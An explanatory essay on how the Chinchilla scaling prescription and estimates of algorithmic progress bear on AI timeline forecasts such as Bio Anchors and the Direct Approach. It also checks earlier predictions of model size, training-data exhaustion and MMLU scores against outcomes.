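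The measured gain from a change in a model's design also depends on the design it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to the *LSTM*, an older design that reads text one token at a time. But their advantage over dense transformers, the ordinary form of the design behind nearly all current language models, stays constant at twofold, so by that comparison their efficiency doesn't grow.

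That twofold figure may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies of mixtures of experts, one with a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The size of the gain differs between the studies, but it grows with compute in both.

### What small experiments can and can't measure

To find out where past gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues ran *ablations*, swapping older components back into a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters one at a time. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. According to the revised paper, a newer way of encoding each token's position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function cut it by 1.17. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the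 network in a stable range, earlier in each layer cut it by 1.87, and simplifying that step cut it by 1.09. Learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

These gains don't multiply. Putting back four old components together reduced efficiency 1.33-fold, whereas the individual results implied a 3.55-fold loss. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the individual gains is 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. (The measured gain was 6.28 in the first version of the paper, from November 2025.) The likely reason is that each design contains parts that work well together, so a single old part does worse in a new model than it did in its original setting. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains of separate improvements will therefore overestimate the total, including when one of those improvements is a new scaling prescription.

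Gundlach and colleagues found less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for roughly the same period. To explain the difference, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and compared how their losses fell with compute. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.28-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 26-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes about thirty times more compute to reach. They extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated a 725-fold gain there for switching from the LSTM to a transformer trained Kaplan's way. Multiplying this by 3.7 for Hoffmann's prescription and 2.6 for everything else gives about 6,930-fold. In the revised version's abstract, they claim only to account for most of the gains.

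The direction of this result is credible. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, where they trained small GPT-style models at two sizes. The improvements they classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold at the sizes tested. Those they classed as dependent on compute made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones.

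The evidence for the 725-fold figure is much weaker, because the figure extrapolates across more than five powers of ten in compute, from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTMs had at most 11.2 million parameters and the transformers at most 29 million. The 63% yearly growth implies that the transformer's advantage grows with compute C as about C^0.34. If that exponent is off by 0.05, the estimate at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP changes by a factor of about 1.8, and if it is off by 0.1, by a factor of more than three.

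Fitting a scaling law to very small models is also risky, as Kaplan's mistakes showed. The vocabulary in these experiments has 50,257 tokens, and the narrowest transformer represents each one with 32 numbers, so the embedding table alone has 1.6 million entries, nearly the whole of the smallest model. The team avoided Kaplan's counting error by measuring the operations directly, but results from a model that is mostly a lookup table may not apply well to large ones. The team also warns that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap, since other researchers have spent years tuning transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs.

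Other estimates suggest that the extrapolation is on the high side. For 2017, it puts the transformer's advantage at 91-fold. Sanderson and colleagues get 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues estimate 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46. The figure near 60 in their paper is an earlier result by other researchers on a translation test.

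*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the scale dependence as conclusively shown, and illustrates it with an extreme model. Capability is usually modeled as AC, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is compute. In this model it is C times the smaller of A and C, so better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds C. The model is useful for seeing why scale dependence matters, but experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP can't establish how closely it matches the real world.

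### The dispute over "halving every eight months"

Ho and colleagues' estimate is the usual source for the claim that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. They collected the size, training data, date and test loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula like Hoffmann's to these data, but let each parameter and token count for more over time, at a constant exponential rate. The compute required for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

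*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, calls this figure mostly an artefact of the method. If developers switch to the transformer once and then only add compute, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, and a fit that attributes efficiency gains to the passage of time counts that growth as new progress. The essay estimates that core algorithms, excluding the transformer itself, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

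Compute and date rise together in the data, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their effects hard to separate. In principle the fit can still separate them, because the data include models of different sizes from the same years. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted the data almost as well as the main one. The data on the 231 models therefore aren't enough to determine whether progress came from a steady stream of discoveries or from a few whose benefits grow with scale. No pair of these models shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so the 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation.

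Forethought used the first version of Gundlach's paper to show how much the measured efficiency gain depends on compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to the LSTM grew 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, doubling about every seven months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it grew only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain came from one change, the switch to the transformer, so the slower rate is weak evidence of how fast a developer with fixed compute would improve today.

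The eight-month figure has another problem, which could make it either too long or too short. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the data don't record how good each developer's methods were. If developers choose their compute budgets partly according to the quality of their methods, the fit mixes the effects of the two. Anson Ho, who was first author on the original estimate, takes this criticism seriously in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and says that the real growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than originally estimated.

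A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. The result depends on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves every 0.67 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to language models and also gets a very wide range of results. Its starting models are too similar in compute to test whether the gains depend on scale.

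Recent estimates of this kind are much higher than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, and Ho's best guess in 2026 is about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. These numbers are compatible with the 30% a year for core algorithms, because they measure performance on tests instead of loss and include gains from better training data and post-training. Ho thinks that much of the gain comes from data, including text written by stronger models. A new split between parameters and tokens contributes to such a total only once, and for PaLM the factor was probably closer to two than to four.

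## Working out which way a timeline forecast should move

A prescription that saves compute can still move the forecast date of an AI milestone later. The direction depends on whether the forecaster has fixed the size of the model, the loss it must reach or the data available for training it. Soon after the Chinchilla paper came out, for example, the researcher Jacob Hilton pointed out that it moved the date in Cotra's Bio Anchors report later by a few years.

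### From a brain to a date

Cotra wanted to know when developers would be able to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the report treats compute as the key bottleneck. The main version of the calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does each second and multiply it by ten, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. The ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks then gives the model's size, N.
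2. Estimate how many examples a model of that size has to learn from. Cotra had this number grow as N^0.8.
3. Multiply the computation per second by the number of examples and by the length of each example in seconds. An example might last a second for predicting the next word of a text, or weeks for a research project.
4. Find the year in which a developer can afford that much compute, given trends in prices, spending and algorithms.

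Cotra did not know how long the training examples would have to be, so Bio Anchors makes separate estimates for short, medium and long ones. The French AI safety centre CeSIA puts the compute required at about 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP respectively. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, put the cost of training on the longer tasks at around a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices. In Bio Anchors, that cost falls each year while the largest affordable training budget rises, eventually to a trillion dollars or more, and the forecast date is when the two meet. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra called this date a proxy, since transformative AI could arrive before or after someone can afford to train it this way.

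The report also has versions that count computation directly, such as one that totals the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Those versions don't contain N, so a new scaling prescription doesn't affect them.

### Hilton's factor of ten

nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, posted the Chinchilla paper to the AI Alignment Forum and guessed that it had implications for Bio Anchors. Hilton replied with the main implication, which is that training compute grows faster with model size N than Cotra assumed. In Cotra's second step, data grows as N^0.8, so compute grows as N × N^0.8 = N^1.8. Under Hoffmann's rule, data grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N².

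Suppose a transformative model has to be 100,000 times larger than current ones. Cotra's rule multiplies training compute by 100,000^1.8, or a billion. The new rule multiplies it by 100,000², or ten billion, so the model needs ten times as much compute as Cotra's rule implied.

The number of years that a factor like this represents is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. A factor of ten takes 1.8 years at the 3.6-fold growth that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the original forecast, and 1.0 years at the later estimate of 10.7-fold.

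The factor of ten is specific to Hilton's example. Karnofsky wrote that models like GPT-3 would have to grow 100 to 1,000 times larger to be in the range of a human brain. A model ten times the size of the brain would then be 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than GPT-3. The correction would be only four- to sixfold, or 0.6 to 1.4 years at the same two growth rates.

Hilton's example also assumes that the old and new rules agree about current models. Anyone who had calibrated the data requirement on GPT-3's actual training would have to correct the starting point too. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but twenty tokens per parameter would have required 3.5 trillion, almost 12 times as many. Together the two corrections come to a factor of nearly 120, which would take 3.7 years to cover at the slower growth rate and 2.0 at the faster.

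The correction would have been much larger if Cotra had used Kaplan's compute-optimal exponent. Cotra based the 0.8 largely on Kaplan's results, but under Kaplan's compute-optimal prescription, data grows only as N^0.37 (the exponent is 0.27 divided by 0.73). The 0.8 is much closer to Kaplan's separate estimate of the data needed to avoid overfitting, which grows as N^0.74. Switching from the compute-optimal exponent to Hoffmann's rule would have raised the requirement in Hilton's example about 1,400-fold, or 5.7 years at the slower rate. To work out how Chinchilla affects a forecast that cites Kaplan, one therefore has to check which exponent its spreadsheet uses.

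*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) warns that Bio Anchors is particularly sensitive to the relationship between model size and compute, because it extrapolates so far, and that such exponents are hard to measure precisely. Across a factor of 100,000 in model size, an error of 0.1 in the data exponent changes the compute requirement 3.2-fold. Cotra had allowed for some of this. Her report, as nostalgebraist found on rereading it, spreads probability broadly over possible exponents, with a substantial share on data growing in proportion to model size or faster. Chinchilla moved the forecast less than Hilton's example suggests, because part of the forecast already assumed similar scaling.

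### The case for moving the date earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied to Hilton that timelines should get shorter overall, because the old projections had been inefficient and developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute. Hilton answered that this depended on whether Chinchilla amounted to several years more progress than expected, and thought it fell far short of that.

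Later measurements support Hilton on the size of the gain. A 1.7- to fourfold saving at PaLM's scale equals 5 to 13 months of compute growth at 3.6-fold a year, or about 3 to 7 months at 10.7-fold. Bio Anchors already included a term for steady improvement in algorithms, so only the saving beyond what that term predicted was new information.

nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the world and with Hilton about the forecast. Progress should come sooner, barring a shortage of data, but the Bio Anchors date moves later because the parameter count in it is fixed. The date depends on when developers can afford a "sufficiently expensive model", one that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. If better training makes smaller models more capable in the meantime, the forecast takes no notice.

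The later date only makes sense as the correction of a mistake, since a discovery doesn't stop developers from training models the old way. Cotra had assumed that a brain-sized model could learn what it needed from a certain amount of data, and Hoffmann's results suggested that this was too little to make good use of a model that large. But nobody knows whether a transformative model has to be trained that well. If the amount of data Cotra assumed would be good enough, the original requirement stands and the date shouldn't move later.

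Readers of Bio Anchors also argued in 2022 that the brain may be a poor guide to how large a model needs to be. An animal can't easily get more data. To double it, the animal would need twice as long to learn or twice the flow of information through its nerves, and a longer childhood makes it more likely to die before it reproduces. Evolution may therefore have made brains too large for their data, much as DeepMind did with Gopher. In that case, a smaller model trained on more data could match a brain.

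Under Hoffmann's rule, compute grows with the square of model size, so the model would need to be only 3.2 times smaller to cancel Hilton's tenfold increase. Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla formula matches PaLM's loss with a model 4.6 times smaller, so such a reduction is possible, at least for language models.

There are good objections to applying this argument to brains. Brains may learn more from each example than neural networks do, and people choose much of what they learn from. Either would make a formula fitted to transformers a poor guide to how a brain trades size against experience. Evolution may also have acted as earlier training, so a brain could draw on much more data than one lifetime supplies. A large model tends to learn faster from new material than a small one that matches it on today's tests, which matters if transformative AI has to pick up new skills quickly. The argument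 is a reason to widen the range of model sizes in a forecast like Cotra's, especially downward, but it doesn't supply a new central estimate.

### Forecasts that fix the loss

*Now this is forecasting*, which explains Epoch AI's *Direct Approach*, calls the earlier Bio Anchors method indirect because it estimates a proxy for performance through an analogy with brains. The *Direct Approach*, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, instead uses Hoffmann's formula to put an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI. It grew out of Barnett's 2021 proposal, described in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, to extrapolate the prediction error of language models until it reached a roughly human level.

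A forecaster can link loss to usefulness through how well a model imitates human writing. The model's loss above the formula's floor measures how much its text differs, per token, from text written by people. As that excess shrinks, a perfect judge needs a longer passage to tell the two apart. At 0.01 above the floor, a judge who starts from even odds needs about 220 tokens to become 90% sure (the natural logarithm of 9, divided by 0.01). The forecaster picks the length over which a model has to pass for human, perhaps that of a scientific paper, then calculates the loss this requires and the compute needed to reach it. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines that compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate a probability for each year.

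If the target loss stays fixed, a better split of compute can only bring the forecast date forward. How far it moves depends on how the forecaster thought developers were splitting compute before, as the middle rows of the table show.

| What the forecaster fixes | What changes | Compute needed | Shift at 3.6-fold yearly growth | Shift at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, in Hilton's example | Data grows as N instead of N^0.8 | 10 times more | 1.8 years later | 1.0 year later |
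| PaLM's loss | From PaLM's actual split to the best one, by Epoch's refit | 1.7 times less | 0.4 years earlier | 0.2 years earlier |
| Loss from following Kaplan's formula at PaLM's compute | From Kaplan's split to Hoffmann's | 26 times less | 2.5 years earlier | 1.4 years earlier |
| A loss 0.01 above the floor | From Hoffmann's published constants to Epoch's refit | 100 times less | 3.6 years earlier | 1.9 years earlier |

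The last row matters most for the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu started from Hoffmann's law, so their forecast already included Chinchilla but not Epoch's 2024 correction of the constants. For a target of 0.01 above the floor, the published constants (with exponents of 0.339 and 0.285) give a minimum training compute of about 3 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch's refit, in which A is 482 and B is 2,085, gives about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The refit barely changed the exponent on model size, yet it shifts this forecast twice as far as Chinchilla shifted Bio Anchors in Hilton's example.

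The reason is the length of the extrapolation. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor by the published constants, and every further reduction takes a lot of compute. The floor is also uncertain. Hoffmann's team put it at 1.69 and Epoch at 1.82, a difference 13 times the target gap. A forecaster who fixes the loss doesn't have to guess the size of a brain, but relies heavily on the floor, which nobody can observe directly.

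### Forecasts that fix the data

Now suppose a forecaster expects developers to have 15 trillion tokens of usable text and no more. A developer who scaled up from GPT-3 by Kaplan's prescription would not use them all until a training run of about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At twenty tokens per parameter, the text runs out with a 750-billion-parameter model and 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 9,000 times less compute. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the shortage arrives seven years sooner. (Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down long before 10²⁹ FLOP, so a careful forecaster wouldn't have trusted the later date anyway.)

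Developers who run out of text can still make their models larger, but this doesn't reduce the penalty for limited data. With Hoffmann's constants, that penalty is 0.07 at 15 trillion tokens, so no amount of compute will bring the loss within 0.01 of the floor. A forecaster who fixes both the data and the target loss may therefore have a date under the old prescription but none under the new one, until developers find more data or learn more from what they have.

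nostalgebraist suspected that Kaplan's team had also overestimated how much data helps. Their runs on small datasets stopped early, when the learning rate was furthest from where it should have been, so those runs would have come out worst. Loss would then seem to fall faster with added data than it really does. This was a conjecture, and the experiments that later explained Kaplan's exponent for model size didn't test it.

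In 2022, forecasters also needed to know why developers had used so little text. If developers had only been following Kaplan's advice, they could use more, but if good text was harder to get than chips, they might not be able to follow the new prescription for long. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion in 2026 suggest that the first explanation was mostly right, and that forecasters who moved their dates much later because they expected a shortage of text were too pessimistic about those years.

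### What Cotra changed in 2022

Cotra revised her forecast a few months after the Chinchilla paper. Her median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability of it arriving by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. Besides its best guess, *Bio Anchors* had included optimistic settings with a median of 2040 and pessimistic settings with a median of 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, so her new median matched the old optimistic one.

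The reason she ranked first was that she had lowered the bar for what the model must do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since AI could then speed up its own development and automate the rest soon after. A model for one field can be smaller than a model for all of them, and it has less need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly. That need had been her main reason for expecting long, compute-intensive training examples.

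She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that something close to a scaled-up language model would be enough. Such a model's training examples last about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in the short version of Bio Anchors, so with the same model size and number of examples it needs about 1/32 as much compute. Her other reasons included that profitable AI would probably attract more research spending, that there was no sign deep learning had stopped improving with scale, and that test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

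Cotra listed Chinchilla and the slow commercial uptake of language models among her reasons for longer timelines, but she had more reasons for shorter timelines and judged them much stronger. One of the least interesting was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. Correcting this error almost exactly offsets the tenfold increase in Hilton's example.

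*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the revision to faster-than-expected gains in algorithmic efficiency and progress in scaling. This explanation fits some items on Cotra's list, but the largest ones concerned what AI would have to do. She also said that most of the changes came from further thought and discussion rather than from events. The review's claim that such models are fragile is better supported, because modest changes to their parameters can move the date by decades.

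### What went wrong with the 2050 date

By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blamed the original miss mainly on Cotra's figure of 30% a year for algorithmic progress. (The miss is relative to later forecasts and trends, since transformative AI in Cotra's sense has no arrival date to check against.)

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. Alexander argues that the study's rate was instead an underestimate, because matching AlexNet was an easy task where researchers had already found most of the savings, and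 progress on harder tasks was faster.

By a rough calculation, the forecast's twelve orders of magnitude would take almost 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress shortens this to 13 years, while correcting only the growth in physical compute shortens it to 18. Cotra's date was later than this calculation gives, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow, but the comparison supports Alexander's ranking of the errors.

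Alexander drew on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), an evaluation of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson set the compute requirement the same way Bio Anchors did. He also added the effect of AI systems speeding up research. With its original settings, the model predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy around 2040.

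Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. Crox's own account is less simple, because Crox made two changes:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The headline date of around 2030 is an average that also includes more cautious and more aggressive scenarios. Epoch's growth rates alone account for less than half of the shift to late 2028. The lower compute requirement alone has a larger effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. Crox estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's curve to estimate how much more effective compute full automation would need. That lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP at 2022 efficiency. Crox concedes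 that this percentage is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

The growth error in Davidson's model came from physical compute as well as algorithms. Crox puts the model's original growth in effective compute at about 2.5-fold a year, lower than Alexander's 3.6, and the later figure at about twelvefold. The settings Crox lists work out to roughly 1.9-fold a year for physical compute and 1.25-fold for software, while Epoch found four- to fivefold and threefold, so both settings were too low by a factor of more than two. Alexander's diagnosis fits Cotra's forecast better than it fits Davidson's, and his claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the date very close is too strong for the model Crox tested.

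A prescription change explains little of the miss in either forecast. In Bio Anchors, accounting for Chinchilla moves the forecast in the wrong direction. If Cotra had known about it in 2020, Hilton's tenfold increase would have added a thirteenth order of magnitude to the twelve and moved the forecast date about two years later. At the 2.5-fold growth rate in Davidson's original settings, the delay would have been two and a half years.

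Chinchilla also helps explain why Cotra's forecast of 30% annual algorithmic progress was too low. Over five years, efficiency that triples annually ends up about 65 times higher than efficiency that grows 30% annually. On a logarithmic scale, a 1.7-fold gain from Chinchilla covers an eighth of that gap, and even a fourfold gain covers only a third. To keep efficiency tripling every year, developers would have to find another 1.7-fold gain about every six months. Later prescription changes may have contributed to the error too, since the systems on which Crox based the lower requirement included o1. But an estimate of the share of tasks automated can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of other improvements.

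## Auditing forecasts of model size, data and test scores

Around the time of the Chinchilla paper, forecasters predicted how big language models would get, when developers would run out of text to train them on, and how well the models would do on exams. Enough time has passed to check those predictions, whereas nobody can check a forecast of transformative AI until the technology arrives.

### Model size

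Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón collected the parameter counts of 139 machine-learning systems for Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021). They found that language models had doubled in size roughly every 18 months until between 2016 and 2018, and every four to eight months after that. They tracked parameters partly because developers usually published the counts and partly because Kaplan's paper had found that model size mattered for performance. They conceded that training compute and the amount of data were arguably more important.

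They did not project the trend, and doing so would have greatly overestimated model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in mid-2020. Doubling that every eight months gives 90 trillion by mid-2026, and doubling it every four months gives 46 quadrillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from June 2026, has 1.6 trillion, so even the slower extrapolation is 56 times too high.

In 2021 many people expected this kind of growth. *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of that year from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called "Bigger is better" a principle of the field. Its examples were Google's Switch Transformer (1.6 trillion parameters) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's WuDao 2.0 (1.75 trillion).

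Known model sizes have hardly grown since then. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times the size of GPT-3, which came out 33 months earlier. At that pace, the largest models would have had nearly 8 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil estimated that the leading models of the time were about a tenth of GPT-4's size, though such estimates are rough because they are based on each service's speed and price. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives several causes for the smaller sizes, including unexpectedly high demand from users. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reports that the market research firm Omdia found frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after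 growing more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2021.

Open models from 2026 fit this pattern. Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. The developers of the strongest closed models don't disclose how large those models are, so the true frontier may be larger, though probably not by a factor of 56. All of these open models have fewer active parameters than GPT-3.

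When models were growing fastest, developers also mostly skipped the most useful sizes. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found many language models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but few in between. Hoffmann's team estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute was 40 to 70 billion parameters, which falls within that gap.

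### Running out of text

In July 2022 nostalgebraist estimated that all publicly available text came to about 3.2 trillion tokens. Nardo treated this as a hard limit and calculated that training sets would reach it in December 2023 if developers switched to Hoffmann's prescription, and in May 2025 if they carried on as before. After that, any extra compute would have to go into larger models.

Nardo also gave equations for the growth of parameters and tokens. The table shows their projections for June 2026, which all assume roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, alongside three models from that year. The third is the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models.

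| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection: Kaplan's prescription | 42 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 0.02 |
| Projection: 2018–2022 trend | 5.2 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 1.5 |
| Projection: Hoffmann's prescription, unlimited text | 0.7 trillion | 41 trillion | 60 |
| Projection: Hoffmann's prescription, 3.2 trillion tokens of text | 9 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 0.4 |
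| Actual: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |
| Actual: Marin | 0.54 trillion | 18 trillion | 34 |
| Actual: K2-Horizon | 0.38 trillion | 15 trillion | 40 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only about a twentieth of the projected compute, so the last column gives the fairest comparison. Nardo's projection for Hoffmann's prescription comes closest if we count total parameters and ignore the limit on text. With the limit, the projection's ratio is far too low, and about four times further off than the old trend's.

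A few months after nostalgebraist's estimate, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues published a more detailed one in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They put the stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages, at 9 trillion words, or about 12 trillion tokens. The summary on Epoch's website, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives a median date of early or mid-2024 for using it all up, depending on the method.

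Both forecasts predicted demand for training data well but were wrong about supply, because developers reached the supposed limits and went past them. In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues list three models with an estimated 4 trillion training tokens each, among them Google's PaLM 2 from 2023, so training sets passed 3.2 trillion about when Nardo expected. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, within months of the median dates. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is slightly more than the whole high-quality stock in the 2022 estimate.

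In 2024, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimated the stock of text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch gave two reasons for the increase. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the stock about fivefold, and that a model could go through the same text several times with little harm, which raised the effective stock another two- to fivefold.

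| Forecast | Stock in tokens | Better extraction | Repetition | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo, using nostalgebraist's estimate (2022) | 3.2 trillion | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Villalobos and colleagues (2022) | About 12 trillion | Mentioned but not counted | Left out | Mentioned but not counted |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 300 trillion | Counted | Counted | Discussed but not counted |

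Better extraction has clearly worked. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team gathered 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens and kept about 23 trillion after removing duplicates and leaked test answers. The team then ran over a thousand small training experiments to decide how often to use each kind of text. The 23 trillion tokens are about seven times nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion, though the comparison is loose because open datasets can include text written by models.

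Repeating training data helps less than Epoch allowed for. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), a set of talk slides, puts the limit at about four passes through the data for dense models and about two for mixtures of experts, which include the DeepSeek, Mistral and Marin models.

Synthetic data, text that models write for training other models, is the hardest of the three to quantify. A commenter on Nardo's article predicted that developers would get around the limit by generating text and checking it before use. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, which over a year is four times the stock of high-quality text estimated in 2022. But the evidence that such text helped was strong only in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

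It is too early to score Epoch's 2024 forecast fully, because its 80% range for when the stock of text will be used up runs from 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028. Epoch also calculated that the text would run out by 2025 if developers used a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, but it did not. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. Training sets double every eight months, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by Scientific American. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens by mid-2028, in line with Epoch's median. Nardo's equations give the same doubling time for Hoffmann's prescription.

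In a poll for the 2022 work, members of Epoch's team put the chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%. This may have been the most useful part of the work, but readers who remembered only the exhaustion date of "before 2026" missed it. The team called the assumptions behind its exhaustion dates unrealistic, because they left out any major innovation in using data.

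### The MMLU contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four tests over the next four years. One test was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that DeepMind later used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher. The average forecast for MMLU was 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023.

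Hoffmann and colleagues list both forecasts beside their own results of 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla (67.5% in the abstract). Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, confirms the 57.1% forecast and rounds the outcome to 68%, which was in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution. Chinchilla's score exceeded the 2023 forecast 15 months early.

The forecast for 2022 was too low by 10.5 percentage points. DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, before the prescription changed, and its score was already 2.9 points above the forecast. Chinchilla added the other 7.6 points with the same compute as Gopher. By this count, almost three quarters of the error came with the change in prescription.

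The second share probably overstates the prescription's effect. Some of the 7.6 points came from DeepMind's other improvements to training. Google also published PaLM the month after Chinchilla. Steinhardt reports in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that PaLM scored 58.7% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. PaLM had far too many parameters for its data by Hoffmann's standard, but it used about four times Chinchilla's compute. Someone would therefore probably have beaten the forecast by June 2022 even under the old prescription, though at a higher cost.

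The first share also reflects more than scale. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 16 points below Gopher, although Hoffmann's formula gives the two models almost the same loss. Differences in the quality of their training text, which the formula doesn't account for, probably explain much of the gap.

A second test in the contest serves as a control because the prescription change played no part in the result. Forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the result was 50.3%, a miss of 37.6 points. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on technical text, achieved that score, and Google announced it on the day the question closed. Having the model solve each problem many times and choosing the most common answer added almost 17 points. Steinhardt guessed that training PaLM by the new prescription would have added about four.

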